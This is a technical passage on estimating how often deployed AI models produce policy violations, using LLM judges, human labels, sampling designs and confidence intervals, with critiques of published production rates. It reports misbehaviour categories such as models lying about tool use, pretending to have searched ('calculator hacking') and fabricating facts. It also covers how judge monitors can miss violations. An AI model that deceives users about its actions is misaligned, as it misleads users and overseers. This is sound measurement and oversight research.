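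Even this is too slow and expensive for every product experiment. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) divide the risk scores into ten bands and estimate the violation rate in each band once. For each version of the product, they multiply these rates by the share of views in each band. This stratified estimate needs no new labels, but it assumes that the rate within a band is the same for every version. In one experiment, the method estimated that the violation rate fell by 1.03 percentage points, while fresh labels gave a fall of 0.70. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, but the rates within bands may also have differed between versions. A pooled correction for two models can fail in the same way.

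### Active sampling

Sampling by risk score sends labellers many obvious violations, although the judge's prediction already accounts for most of these. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead sample the outputs on which a model is most likely to be wrong. They use the weighted difference estimator, so each residual has a weight of 1/πᵢ. The best inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual. As a practical measure of uncertainty for yes/no labels, they use

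uᵢ = 2 × min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is now the model's predicted probability of a violation. This measure is highest at 50% and zero when the model is certain.

When violations are rare, this rule samples too few outputs that the judge does not flag. Suppose the judge's probabilities are right on average, at 7.4% for flagged outputs and 0.01% for unflagged ones. The rule would give 1,600 of the 2,000 labels to flagged outputs, and the standard error would be no smaller than with a simple random sample. Replacing uᵢ with the square root of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gives the Neyman allocation.

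| How the 2,000 labels are drawn | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 11 | 1,989 | 50 |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Neyman allocation | 248 | 1,752 | 25 |
| In proportion to uᵢ | 1,600 | 400 | 50 |
| Half in proportion to uᵢ, half uniformly | 805 | 1,195 | 29 |

Drawing half of the labels uniformly removes most of the problem. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling by estimating its variance, with a safety margin in case the error estimates are wrong. They tested the method on an election survey, using a model trained on so little data that its uncertainty estimates were poor. Active sampling alone was less precise than uniform sampling, and the mixture was more precise than either.

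The best mixture in the rare-violation log is about 85% uniform, but to find it the developer would need to know how often the judge misses violations, which the sample is meant to measure. A large fixed share of uniform sampling is safer when a pilot is unlikely to find any misses.

A developer can also update the model and the selection probabilities after every label. In the method of Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, each round selects one output from those still unlabelled and produces this estimate:

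(1/N) × [violations already found + predicted violations among the remaining outputs + (hᵢ − pᵢ)/qᵢ]

Here i is the output selected in that round and qᵢ is its chance of selection. The final estimate is the average over all rounds. It is unbiased because the method fixes the predictions and probabilities for each round before making the draw. Its confidence intervals are valid in large samples only if each remaining output also has at least a fixed fraction of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

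### Confidence intervals with few or no violations

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a roughly normal distribution and that the sample gives a good estimate of the standard error. Both assumptions fail when the sample contains very few violations.

With the even split, labellers usually find no violations among the unflagged outputs. The estimate is then about 40 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 4, so the 95% interval runs from 32 to 48 and excludes the true rate of 50. Over all possible samples, fewer than 40% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

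Wu and colleagues found a similar failure in data on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the 95% intervals from three active sampling methods contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that when the sample missed these frauds, both the fraud rate and the standard error were underestimated. All three methods included some uniform sampling, so giving every transaction a minimum chance of selection does not by itself make the intervals reliable.

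*Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the usual confidence interval shrinks to exactly zero when the sample contains no violations. Bootstrap intervals do the same, because they come from repeatedly resampling labelled data that has no violations in it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better for rates near zero.

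The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, a count as low as the observed one, or one as high, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. With no violations in n labels, the upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 1,000 labels this is 368 per 100,000. The earlier figure of 300 is a one-sided limit, which uses the full 5% for the upper end.

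*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in almost every simulated setting, while the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89% in an extreme case. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, but the extra width is usually worth accepting when the goal is to rule out a high violation rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to harmful model outputs.

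For a stratified sample, the developer can calculate a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each stratum, multiply both limits by the stratum's share of the log, and add the results. The combined interval has at least 95% coverage. With 74 violations among 1,000 flagged outputs and none among 1,000 unflagged ones, the interval runs from about 30 to 490 violations per 100,000 outputs. A simple random sample of 2,000 with one violation gives an interval of about 1 to 280 per 100,000.

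The even split therefore raises the lower limit, but it also raises the upper limit because only half the labels go to unflagged outputs, where the judge may have missed violations. It works well for showing that violations occur, but a developer who wants to show that the rate is below some ceiling should label mostly unflagged outputs.

Clopper-Pearson intervals do not apply directly when every output has a different weight. Distribution-free intervals still work because they require only that the values fall between known limits, such as 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues use a simple one based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it is far too wide here, with a margin of about 4,300 per 100,000 for the even split. It is this wide because it allows for labels as variable as they would be if half of the outputs in the log were violations.

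Intervals based on betting are narrower. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 0.3% of outputs are violations. At fair odds for that rate, staking everything on "harmless" multiplies the money by 1/0.997 after each clean label. After 1,000 clean labels, the gambler has about $20. If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 1 in 20, so the developer can reject 0.3% with 95% confidence. The interval contains every rate that this test doesn't reject, and in this case its upper limit equals the one-sided exact limit.

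A gambler who bets everything would lose it all at the first violation, so practical methods bet less and adjust the bet as labels arrive. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops confidence intervals from such bets, including for samples drawn without replacement. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends them to unequal selection probabilities. The intervals remain valid even if the developer checks them after every label and stops once they are narrow enough.

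Betting intervals are still wide when some weights are large. If an unlabelled output could have five times the average weight, 2,000 labels with no violations may give an upper limit no lower than 400 equally weighted ones would. Shekhar and colleagues therefore warn that sampling by a score of unknown accuracy can produce very wide intervals. They suggest instead using such a score to adjust the estimate. The adjustment's coefficient is learned from earlier labels, much like GREG's slope.

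### Repeated outputs from the same user

One user may elicit many violations, for example by repeatedly using a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. This does not affect the standard error for the log if the developer samples outputs individually. In the rare-violation log, the simple random sample has a standard error of 50 per 100,000 whether the 500 violations come from 500 users or from one.

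It does matter if the developer samples users or conversations and labels several outputs from each. With k outputs per user, the variance is larger than for individually sampled outputs by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between labels for outputs from the same user. If labellers read ten outputs from each of 200 users and r is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 2,000 labels are worth only about 540. If all the labels are clean, the sample provides no estimate of r. In the worst case, all of a user's outputs violate or none do, and the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 3/2,000.

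Repeated violations by the same user also make forecasts less certain, however the developer samples the log. Suppose violating users arrive independently at a steady average rate, and 500 violations are expected per month. The standard deviation of the monthly count is about 22 if each of these users elicits one violation, and about 71 if each elicits ten. A single user who elicits 300 violations could account for most of one month's total and be absent the next.

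For a forecast, the developer should therefore treat users, not outputs, as the independent units and calculate the standard error from each user's total contribution. This standard error is still unreliable when there are only a few users. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that normal-theory intervals have the wrong coverage in small samples even when they are adjusted for clustering. If the 74 violations in the flagged sample came from six users, the developer would have a good estimate for last month's flagged outputs but only six independent examples of the behaviour that might recur next month.

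## Is it better to correct for the judge's error rates?

The main alternative to GREG, the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses measurements of the judge's recall and false-positive rate to calculate the violation rate from the judge rate. GREG does not require these measurements, and if people can label a random sample of the current log, it usually gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. The correction is more useful when there are no labels from the current log, but it then depends on the judge's error rates being the same as when they were measured.

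### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the earlier formula for the judge rate J in terms of the human-label rate H, the judge's recall r and its false-positive rate f:

J = rH + f(1 − H) = f + (r − f)H

Solving for H gives

Ĥ_RG = (J − f) / (r − f)

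In the log with 1% prevalence, the judge has 80% recall (r) and a 2% false-positive rate (f), and it flags 2.78% of outputs. The corrected estimate is (2.78% − 2%) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1%. Subtracting f removes the flags that the judge would raise even if nothing violated the policy. Dividing by r − f allows for the violations the judge misses.

The estimate is exact here because both assumed error rates are correct. The next table shows the estimate for the same log when the developer assumes slightly different rates.

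| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 1.00% |
| 70% | 2% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.89% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 1.63% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 80% | 3% | −0.29% |

A ten-percentage-point error in recall changes the estimate by less than 0.2 points, but a half-point error in the false-positive rate changes it by more than 0.6. Most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on the small difference between the judge's flag rate, 2.78%, and its false-positive rate, 2%.

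### Why the correction is noisier than GREG

Suppose the developer estimates both error rates from 2,000 randomly drawn labels. The sample contains about 20 violations and 1,980 harmless outputs, and the judge wrongly flags about 40 of the harmless ones. The number of these false alarms typically varies by about six from sample to sample. Six more would lower the estimate to about 0.6%, and six fewer would raise it to about 1.4%.

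If n₁ is the number of labelled violations and n₀ the number of labelled harmless outputs, then in a very large log

variance of Ĥ_RG ≈ [H² × r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − H)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (r − f)²

This gives a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the labels alone and 0.20 for GREG. More than 90% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate. The corrected estimate is still far more accurate than the raw judge rate, which is 1.78 points too high.

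At 0.1% prevalence, the standard error would be about 0.40 percentage points, four times the rate. About one sample in seven would contain no violations, making it impossible to estimate recall from that sample.

When the error rates come from a random sample of the same log, the correction can be rewritten in a familiar form:

Ĥ_RG = mean label in the sample + [1/(r − f)] × (mean score in the log − mean score in the sample)

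This is GREG's formula with a slope of 1/(r − f). In the first sample of 2,000, which had 24 violations and slightly too many flagged outputs, the slope is 1.30 and the estimate is 0.98%. The difference estimator gives 1.03% and GREG gives 1.15%.

The Rogan-Gladen slope is too steep for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For such a judge, r − f is between 0 and 1, so the slope is above 1. The best slope is a difference between two violation rates, so it can't exceed 1. The difference estimator has a slope of exactly 1, which is closer to the best slope, so it has a lower variance.

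For a very large log, the algebra simplifies to

variance of Ĥ_RG ≈ (variance of Ĥ_GREG) / ρ²

The squared correlation ρ² is 0.22 in this log, so the Rogan-Gladen variance is about 4.5 times GREG's. The correction has lower variance than the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, which is hard for a judge to achieve when violations are rare.

### What comparisons have found

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026) proves that this ranking holds in general for yes/no judges. In large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance, followed by the untuned version (the difference estimator) and then Rogan-Gladen. The tuned version is also efficient, meaning that without further assumptions about the judge, no other well-behaved estimator has a lower large-sample variance.

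The paper tested the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 labels. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of item, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned method. The simulated prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, so the tests did not cover rare violations.

It also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, and the estimates used human votes on a tenth of the comparisons, which was only 40 to 50 votes per pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100.

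In October 2026, Choi and colleagues asked whether the correction needs fewer labels than simple random labelling. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each judged the other seven models' answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. The correction saved labels for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, which has text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

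The correction helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, where random labelling would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as random labelling. Accuracy is again a poor guide to whether the correction saves labels, because most of GPT-5.5's answers are correct and a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly all of them.

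These figures assume an ideal split of the labels between correct and incorrect answers, but nobody knows which answers are correct before labelling them. Choi and colleagues do not count the work of finding enough of each. In the 1% log, the ideal split of 2,000 labels would be about 56 violations and 1,944 harmless outputs. Finding 56 violations by random sampling would mean reading about 5,600 outputs, and the standard error would fall only from 0.42 to 0.41 points.

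Running the judge also costs money, so for the six pairs that saved labels, the correction was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

The result is evidence against using fresh labels for a Rogan-Gladen correction, but not against using judges in general, since GREG with the same judges can still reduce the number of labels needed.

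### Reusing error rates from another set of outputs

The one advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can use error rates measured on a different set of outputs. A developer may need an estimate within an hour of a release, before anyone has labelled the new outputs. Privacy rules may also let a judge score conversations that employees aren't allowed to read. In either case, the developer could use error rates from last month's log, or from a test set in which half of the outputs are violations.

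Suppose the violation rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so that the judge now flags 3.56% of outputs. The estimates depend on what the developer carries over from the old log.

| Carried over from the old log | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate (Rogan-Gladen) | 2.00% |
| Mean residual (difference estimator) | 1.78% |
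| Violation rates among flagged and unflagged outputs (GREG) | 1.22% |

Only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer. When violations become more common, a larger share of the judge's flags are correct (here 45% instead of 29%), so the old group rates that GREG uses no longer apply.

This correction works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output violates the policy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, attributes this condition to earlier work by Lee and colleagues. In practice, some violations are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose three quarters of violations are weapons instructions, of which the judge catches 95%, and the rest encourage self-harm, of which it catches 35%. Its overall recall is 80%. If the proportions reverse, recall falls to 50%, even though the judge still catches the same share of each kind.

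If the total violation rate were still 1%, the judge would flag 2.48% of outputs. Correcting this with the old error rates would give an estimate of 0.62%, so the developer would see a large improvement even though the true rate had not changed.

A change in the harmless outputs can do even more damage. If users start asking for more crime fiction and the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the estimate rises to 1.63%. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a short proof of the general formula. Let Δr and Δf be the changes in recall and false-positive rate since the developer measured them. The new judge rate is then

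J = f + (r − f)H + Δr × H + Δf × (1 − H)

where r and f are the old values. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f leaves an error of

[Δr × H + Δf × (1 − H)] / (r − f)

At 1% prevalence, a change in the judge's false-positive rate affects the corrected estimate 99 times as much as an equal change in its recall. Both effects are larger when the gap between recall and the false-positive rate, r − f, is small.

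Li measured the problem on AI agents that fix software bugs, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. The study compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 issues, with language models judging the fixes. The error in the estimated change between versions was 3.8 percentage points using the judges' raw verdicts and 19.5 points after correcting with the old version's error rates. Part of this increase comes from sampling noise in the error rates, which dividing by r − f also magnifies.

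In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, judges wrongly accepted more failed fixes from the more capable configurations. If violations from newer models are also harder to recognise, the judge's recall will fall from one release to the next, and correcting with old error rates will make new models look safer than they are. Coding mistakes may be a poor guide to policy violations, but developers are most tempted to reuse old error rates when they release a new model.

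Fiedler found that the danger of applying one model's error rates to another varies by subject. When Gemma 4 31B judged two models' answers to MMLU-Pro maths questions, r − f was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. In biology it was 0.18 and 0.53, so using one model's error rates for both could lead someone to conclude confidently that the better model was worse.

Fiedler recommends checking whether r − f differs between models before sharing error rates. That check needs labels from the new model, and a small sample may not be enough. With 500 random labels, the standard error of the false-positive rate is about 0.63 points, so the developer could easily miss the half-point rise in the crime-fiction example. A developer who has random labels from the current log can also use them directly in GREG.

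A developer with no current labels can still report a range. If the false-positive rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 2.5%, the violation rate in the 1% log could be between 0.36% and 1.63%. A single figure of 1.00% would hide how much the estimate depends on the assumed false-positive rate.

### Maximum likelihood and limits on the judge's errors

Another approach estimates H, r and f together by choosing the values that make the observed data most likely. A labelled output is one of four types, with these probabilities:

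- violating and flagged: H × r
- violating and not flagged: H × (1 − r)
- harmless and flagged: (1 − H) × f
- harmless and not flagged: (1 − H) × (1 − f)

An unlabelled output is flagged with probability rH + f(1 − H). Multiplying the probabilities of all the outputs gives the likelihood.

With a yes/no judge and no limits on r and f, correcting for the judge's error rates gives the post-stratified estimate, which is 1.15% in the first sample. The two match because H, r and f contain the same information as the judge rate and the violation rates among flagged and unflagged outputs. Modelling the judge's errors therefore improves on GREG only if the developer knows something more about them.

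If the developer knew r and f exactly, the standard error in the 1% log would fall from 0.20 to about 0.02 points, because the million judge scores would almost determine the violation rate by themselves. But the developer would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.15 points, or the bias would outweigh the gain. Measuring it that precisely takes nearly 9,000 labelled harmless outputs. A team could collect that many in five months by labelling 2,000 outputs a month, provided neither the judge nor the harmless traffic changed.

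In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called constrained maximum likelihood, which restricts r and f to ranges instead of fixing them. The limits reduce the variance but can add bias. If the limits are wrong and stay fixed, the bias remains however many labels the developer collects, so the method makes most sense when labels are scarce.

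The limits can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the same labelled sample. They use 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the error rate with 75% probability, given the labels and a starting assumption that all rates are equally likely. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. Their theory covers only fixed values of r and f, so only experiments support this version.

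In one experiment, the task was to estimate how often the model Alpaca-7B produced unsafe replies, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. Dividing the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few labels. These gains are worthwhile for a small study.

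The results were much worse when failures were rare. In a simulation with a 1% failure rate, 100 labels and a judge with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the average estimate was 1.8%. The root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points, so a few estimates must have been far too high. Using the labels alone would have given an error of about 1 point. Shen and colleagues note that the method has trouble when the labelled sample contains few failures, and at a 1% failure rate, 37% of 100-label samples contain none. The simulation did not go beyond 100 labels, so the method may do better with 2,000. A team measuring rare violations should still test it on simulated logs before relying on it.

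## What do published production rates measure?

The violation rates that AI developers publish for production traffic are mostly judge rates. Social media platforms publish similar-looking rates, but the best-known of these estimate the human-label rate, because they are based on random samples that people label.

### OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a deployment simulation study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, over two weeks in March 2026. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, is a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It graded one reply per conversation, using a fixed prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 for some of these kinds, and the team's forecast for GPT-5.4.

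| Category | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

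The log is only part of what these models wrote. The study leaves out:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

It also covers only the Thinking versions of the models. For example, a harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 does not apply to a customer-service bot that another company runs on GPT-5.4.

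Sampling error within this log is modest. The harassment rate corresponds to about 444 flagged replies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57 to 69 per 100,000. The self-harm rate corresponds to about 26, which gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

The judge's errors could matter much more. If it catches 80% of harassing replies and never flags a harmless one, the human-label rate is about 79 per 100,000. If it catches the same 80% but also wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 harmless replies, a false-positive rate of just 0.05%, the human-label rate is only about 17 per 100,000.

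OpenAI had already validated the graders for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The study does not give the graders' recall or false-positive rate on production traffic, or the number of human labels used in the validation. An ordinary test set would be too small to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. By the rule of three, a judge that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples could still wrongly flag up to 300 per 100,000, almost five times the published harassment rate.

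Small changes in the judge's errors could also explain differences between releases. The reported hate rate more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but a rise of about 0.02 percentage points in the judge's false-positive rate would have produced the same increase. The false-positive rate could rise if the new model quoted offensive language more often in harmless contexts. Changing the judge can also change the reported rate. OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's results on another safety test because it had changed its graders since the original system card.

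### Why accurate forecasts do not test the judge

The study mainly aimed to forecast these rates before a release. The team took conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. The forecast was the share of those replies that the judge flagged. After the release, the same judge graded the new model's real replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as part of the company's safety review before release.

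Across three releases, forecast and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

None of this tests whether the judge is right. Let H_sim be the rate at which labellers would find violations in the simulated replies, and H_prod the rate in the real ones. If the judge has the same recall r and false-positive rate f on both, then

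forecast = f + (r − f) × H_sim

production rate = f + (r − f) × H_prod

The two figures match when H_sim equals H_prod, for any r and f. They can also match when the judge is useless. For example, if the judge flagged 50 of every 100,000 replies at random, the forecast and measured rates would both be 50 per 100,000.

False positives can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose labellers would find 10 violations per 100,000 simulated replies and 20 per 100,000 real ones, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2. A judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 30 of every 100,000 harmless replies would flag about 38 and 46 per 100,000, and the forecast would seem too low by a factor of only 1.2.

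Williams and colleagues investigated why their forecasts missed. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own production conversations, which removed differences in user requests. Most of the largest errors remained, so the likely cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. This analysis cannot detect the judge's errors either, because the same judge graded every set of replies. The forecasts are good evidence of how closely simulated replies resemble real ones, which is what the team designed them to test.

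### The comparison with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot read OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results with GPT-5 Thinking.

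About 95% of the WildChat rates were within a factor of 11 of the production rates. Williams and colleagues report a version of this comparison for three models, in which the WildChat rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In six categories linked to tool use, such as lying about tools, the WildChat errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

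In a sample of 100,000 replies, one flag corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. Measuring a behaviour's rate takes far more replies than detecting it. At GPT-5.4's self-harm rate, the sample would contain about four flagged replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.001% to 0.01%, before accounting for judge errors.

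Sheahan and Carroll treat the production rates as ground truth, but those rates also come from GPT-5 Thinking's labels. So the comparison shows that old public conversations can roughly reproduce the rate at which the judge flags outputs in recent private ones.

A rate can depend on what the judge sees. For categories such as fabricated facts, the judge normally reads the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, because a fabrication counts only if the model indicated in its reasoning that the information was untrue. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning, the average error across these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A team collecting human labels for these categories would also have to decide whether to show labellers the reasoning.

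They also compared 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge left the ranking almost unchanged, but o3 could have the same preference. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, provides better evidence for the ranking. It put the 11 models common to both comparisons in nearly the same order. Agreement on the order does not validate the rates, because a judge could flag twice as many replies from every model as people would and still rank the models correctly.

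OpenAI's study did not take advantage of WildChat's conversations being public. Anyone could generate new replies to them, pay people to label a random sample, and publish the judge's error rates without exposing private chats.

### Searches that do not measure a rate

Some large reviews look for individual violations and don't estimate how common they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms in that period and generated around 133 million exchanges.

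Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors try to elicit harmful replies. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

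The 30 transcripts are a probability sample, so they support a conclusion about the other red-teaming transcripts, but a weak one. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence. Staff could have read all 378 with little effort, and this group deserved a closer look because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

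The Next Web does not mention anyone reading unflagged transcripts. If nobody did, the review provides no evidence of what Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample would have helped only a little. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the rate of misuse could still have been 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges. A sample of that size can show that a judge misses something common, but it cannot rule out one dangerous contractor. To find one, it would make more sense to lower the judge's threshold and read the transcripts it then flags.

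A search can also miss transcripts because they were never in the set being searched. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had reached the internet and affected outside parties. An early search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found only while preparing files for the evaluation group METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but Claude would not have seen a case that left none of those signs.

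Counts of detected violations have a similar limitation. Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known illegal images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The total can rise because of more abuse, more users or better detection, and the count alone doesn't show which.

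### Comparison with social media platforms

Two published rates can be almost equal and still measure different things. OpenAI's rate for sexual content, 0.11%, is the share of GPT-5.4's replies that another model, the judge, flagged. Meta's rate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram in 2026, 0.09–0.11%, is the share of views, estimated from a sample, that went to posts human reviewers judged to break Meta's rules.

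YouTube's violative view rate also comes from human review. The company sends a sample of videos to its reviewers and estimates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. When YouTube first published the rate in 2021, it was 0.16–0.18%. Pinterest uses a language model to label its random samples, and people check some of them every day.

Human review is easier for platforms because most of the content they measure is not private. Meta excludes private messages, the closest equivalent to a conversation with a chatbot, from its figures. Human labels can also change, as they did on Instagram when Meta changed its reviewers' training.

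AI developers' own figures can be just as hard to compare. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* describes an Anthropic analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, in which classifiers found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300, or 77 per 100,000. OpenAI's nearest category, replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, has a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic counted whole conversations with the potential for harm, while OpenAI counted single replies that actually reinforced such beliefs, so the gap does not show that Claude is worse.

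### What human labels would add to the harassment rate

OpenAI could turn its harassment figure into an estimate of the human-label rate, using the 700,000 graded GPT-5.4 replies as the log. People could start by reading all 444 flagged replies. If they agreed with the judge on 311 of them, the human-label rate in the log would be at least 44 per 100,000. This lower bound would have no sampling error because people would have read every flagged reply.

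The upper limit depends on how many unflagged replies people also read. If they draw those replies at random and find no harassment in them, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Unflagged replies labelled | Human-label rate (per 100,000) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44 to 194 |
| 10,000 | 44 to 74 |
| 30,000 | 44 to 54 |
| 100,000 | 44 to 47 |

Labellers would probably find some violations. If the judge's recall is 80%, it missed about 78 harassing replies, and a sample of 30,000 would contain about three of them. If they found exactly three, the estimate would be 54 per 100,000, with an interval of about 46 to 74. The published rate of 63.4 is inside that interval, so the team would then have evidence that it was roughly right.

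Labelling 30,000 replies at one minute each would take 500 hours. That is a lot of work for one number, but the same labels could serve all 11 of the study's categories of disallowed content if labellers checked each reply against every policy. Reading only the flagged replies takes much less time. GPT-5.4 had about 2,200 flags across those 11 categories, so a team that could label only a few thousand replies could check them all and learn how many were false alarms.

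The labellers would have to be very accurate. If they wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000, they would add about three false violations to the sample of 30,000, as many as the real ones. Having a second person check every reply marked as violating would remove most of these errors with little extra work, because so few would be marked.

The same plan would be much less useful for self-harm. People could read the 26 flagged replies in half an hour. But even if they read 30,000 unflagged replies and found no violations, there could still be up to 10 missed violations per 100,000, nearly three times the published rate of 3.7. Lowering that limit to 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 labels, or 5,000 hours of reading.

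## What happens when judge and labellers share blind spots?

GREG estimates how often human labellers would mark an output as harmful, so its estimate leaves out any violation they fail to recognise. The developer can at least see the disagreement if the judge recognises the violation, but if the judge misses it too, the output gets the same label and score as a harmless one.

### The bias for the true rate

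The difference estimator averages the human-label rate H, which differs from the true rate T only where the labellers are wrong. Each harmless output that they would mark adds one to the count, and each violation that they would miss takes one away. Therefore

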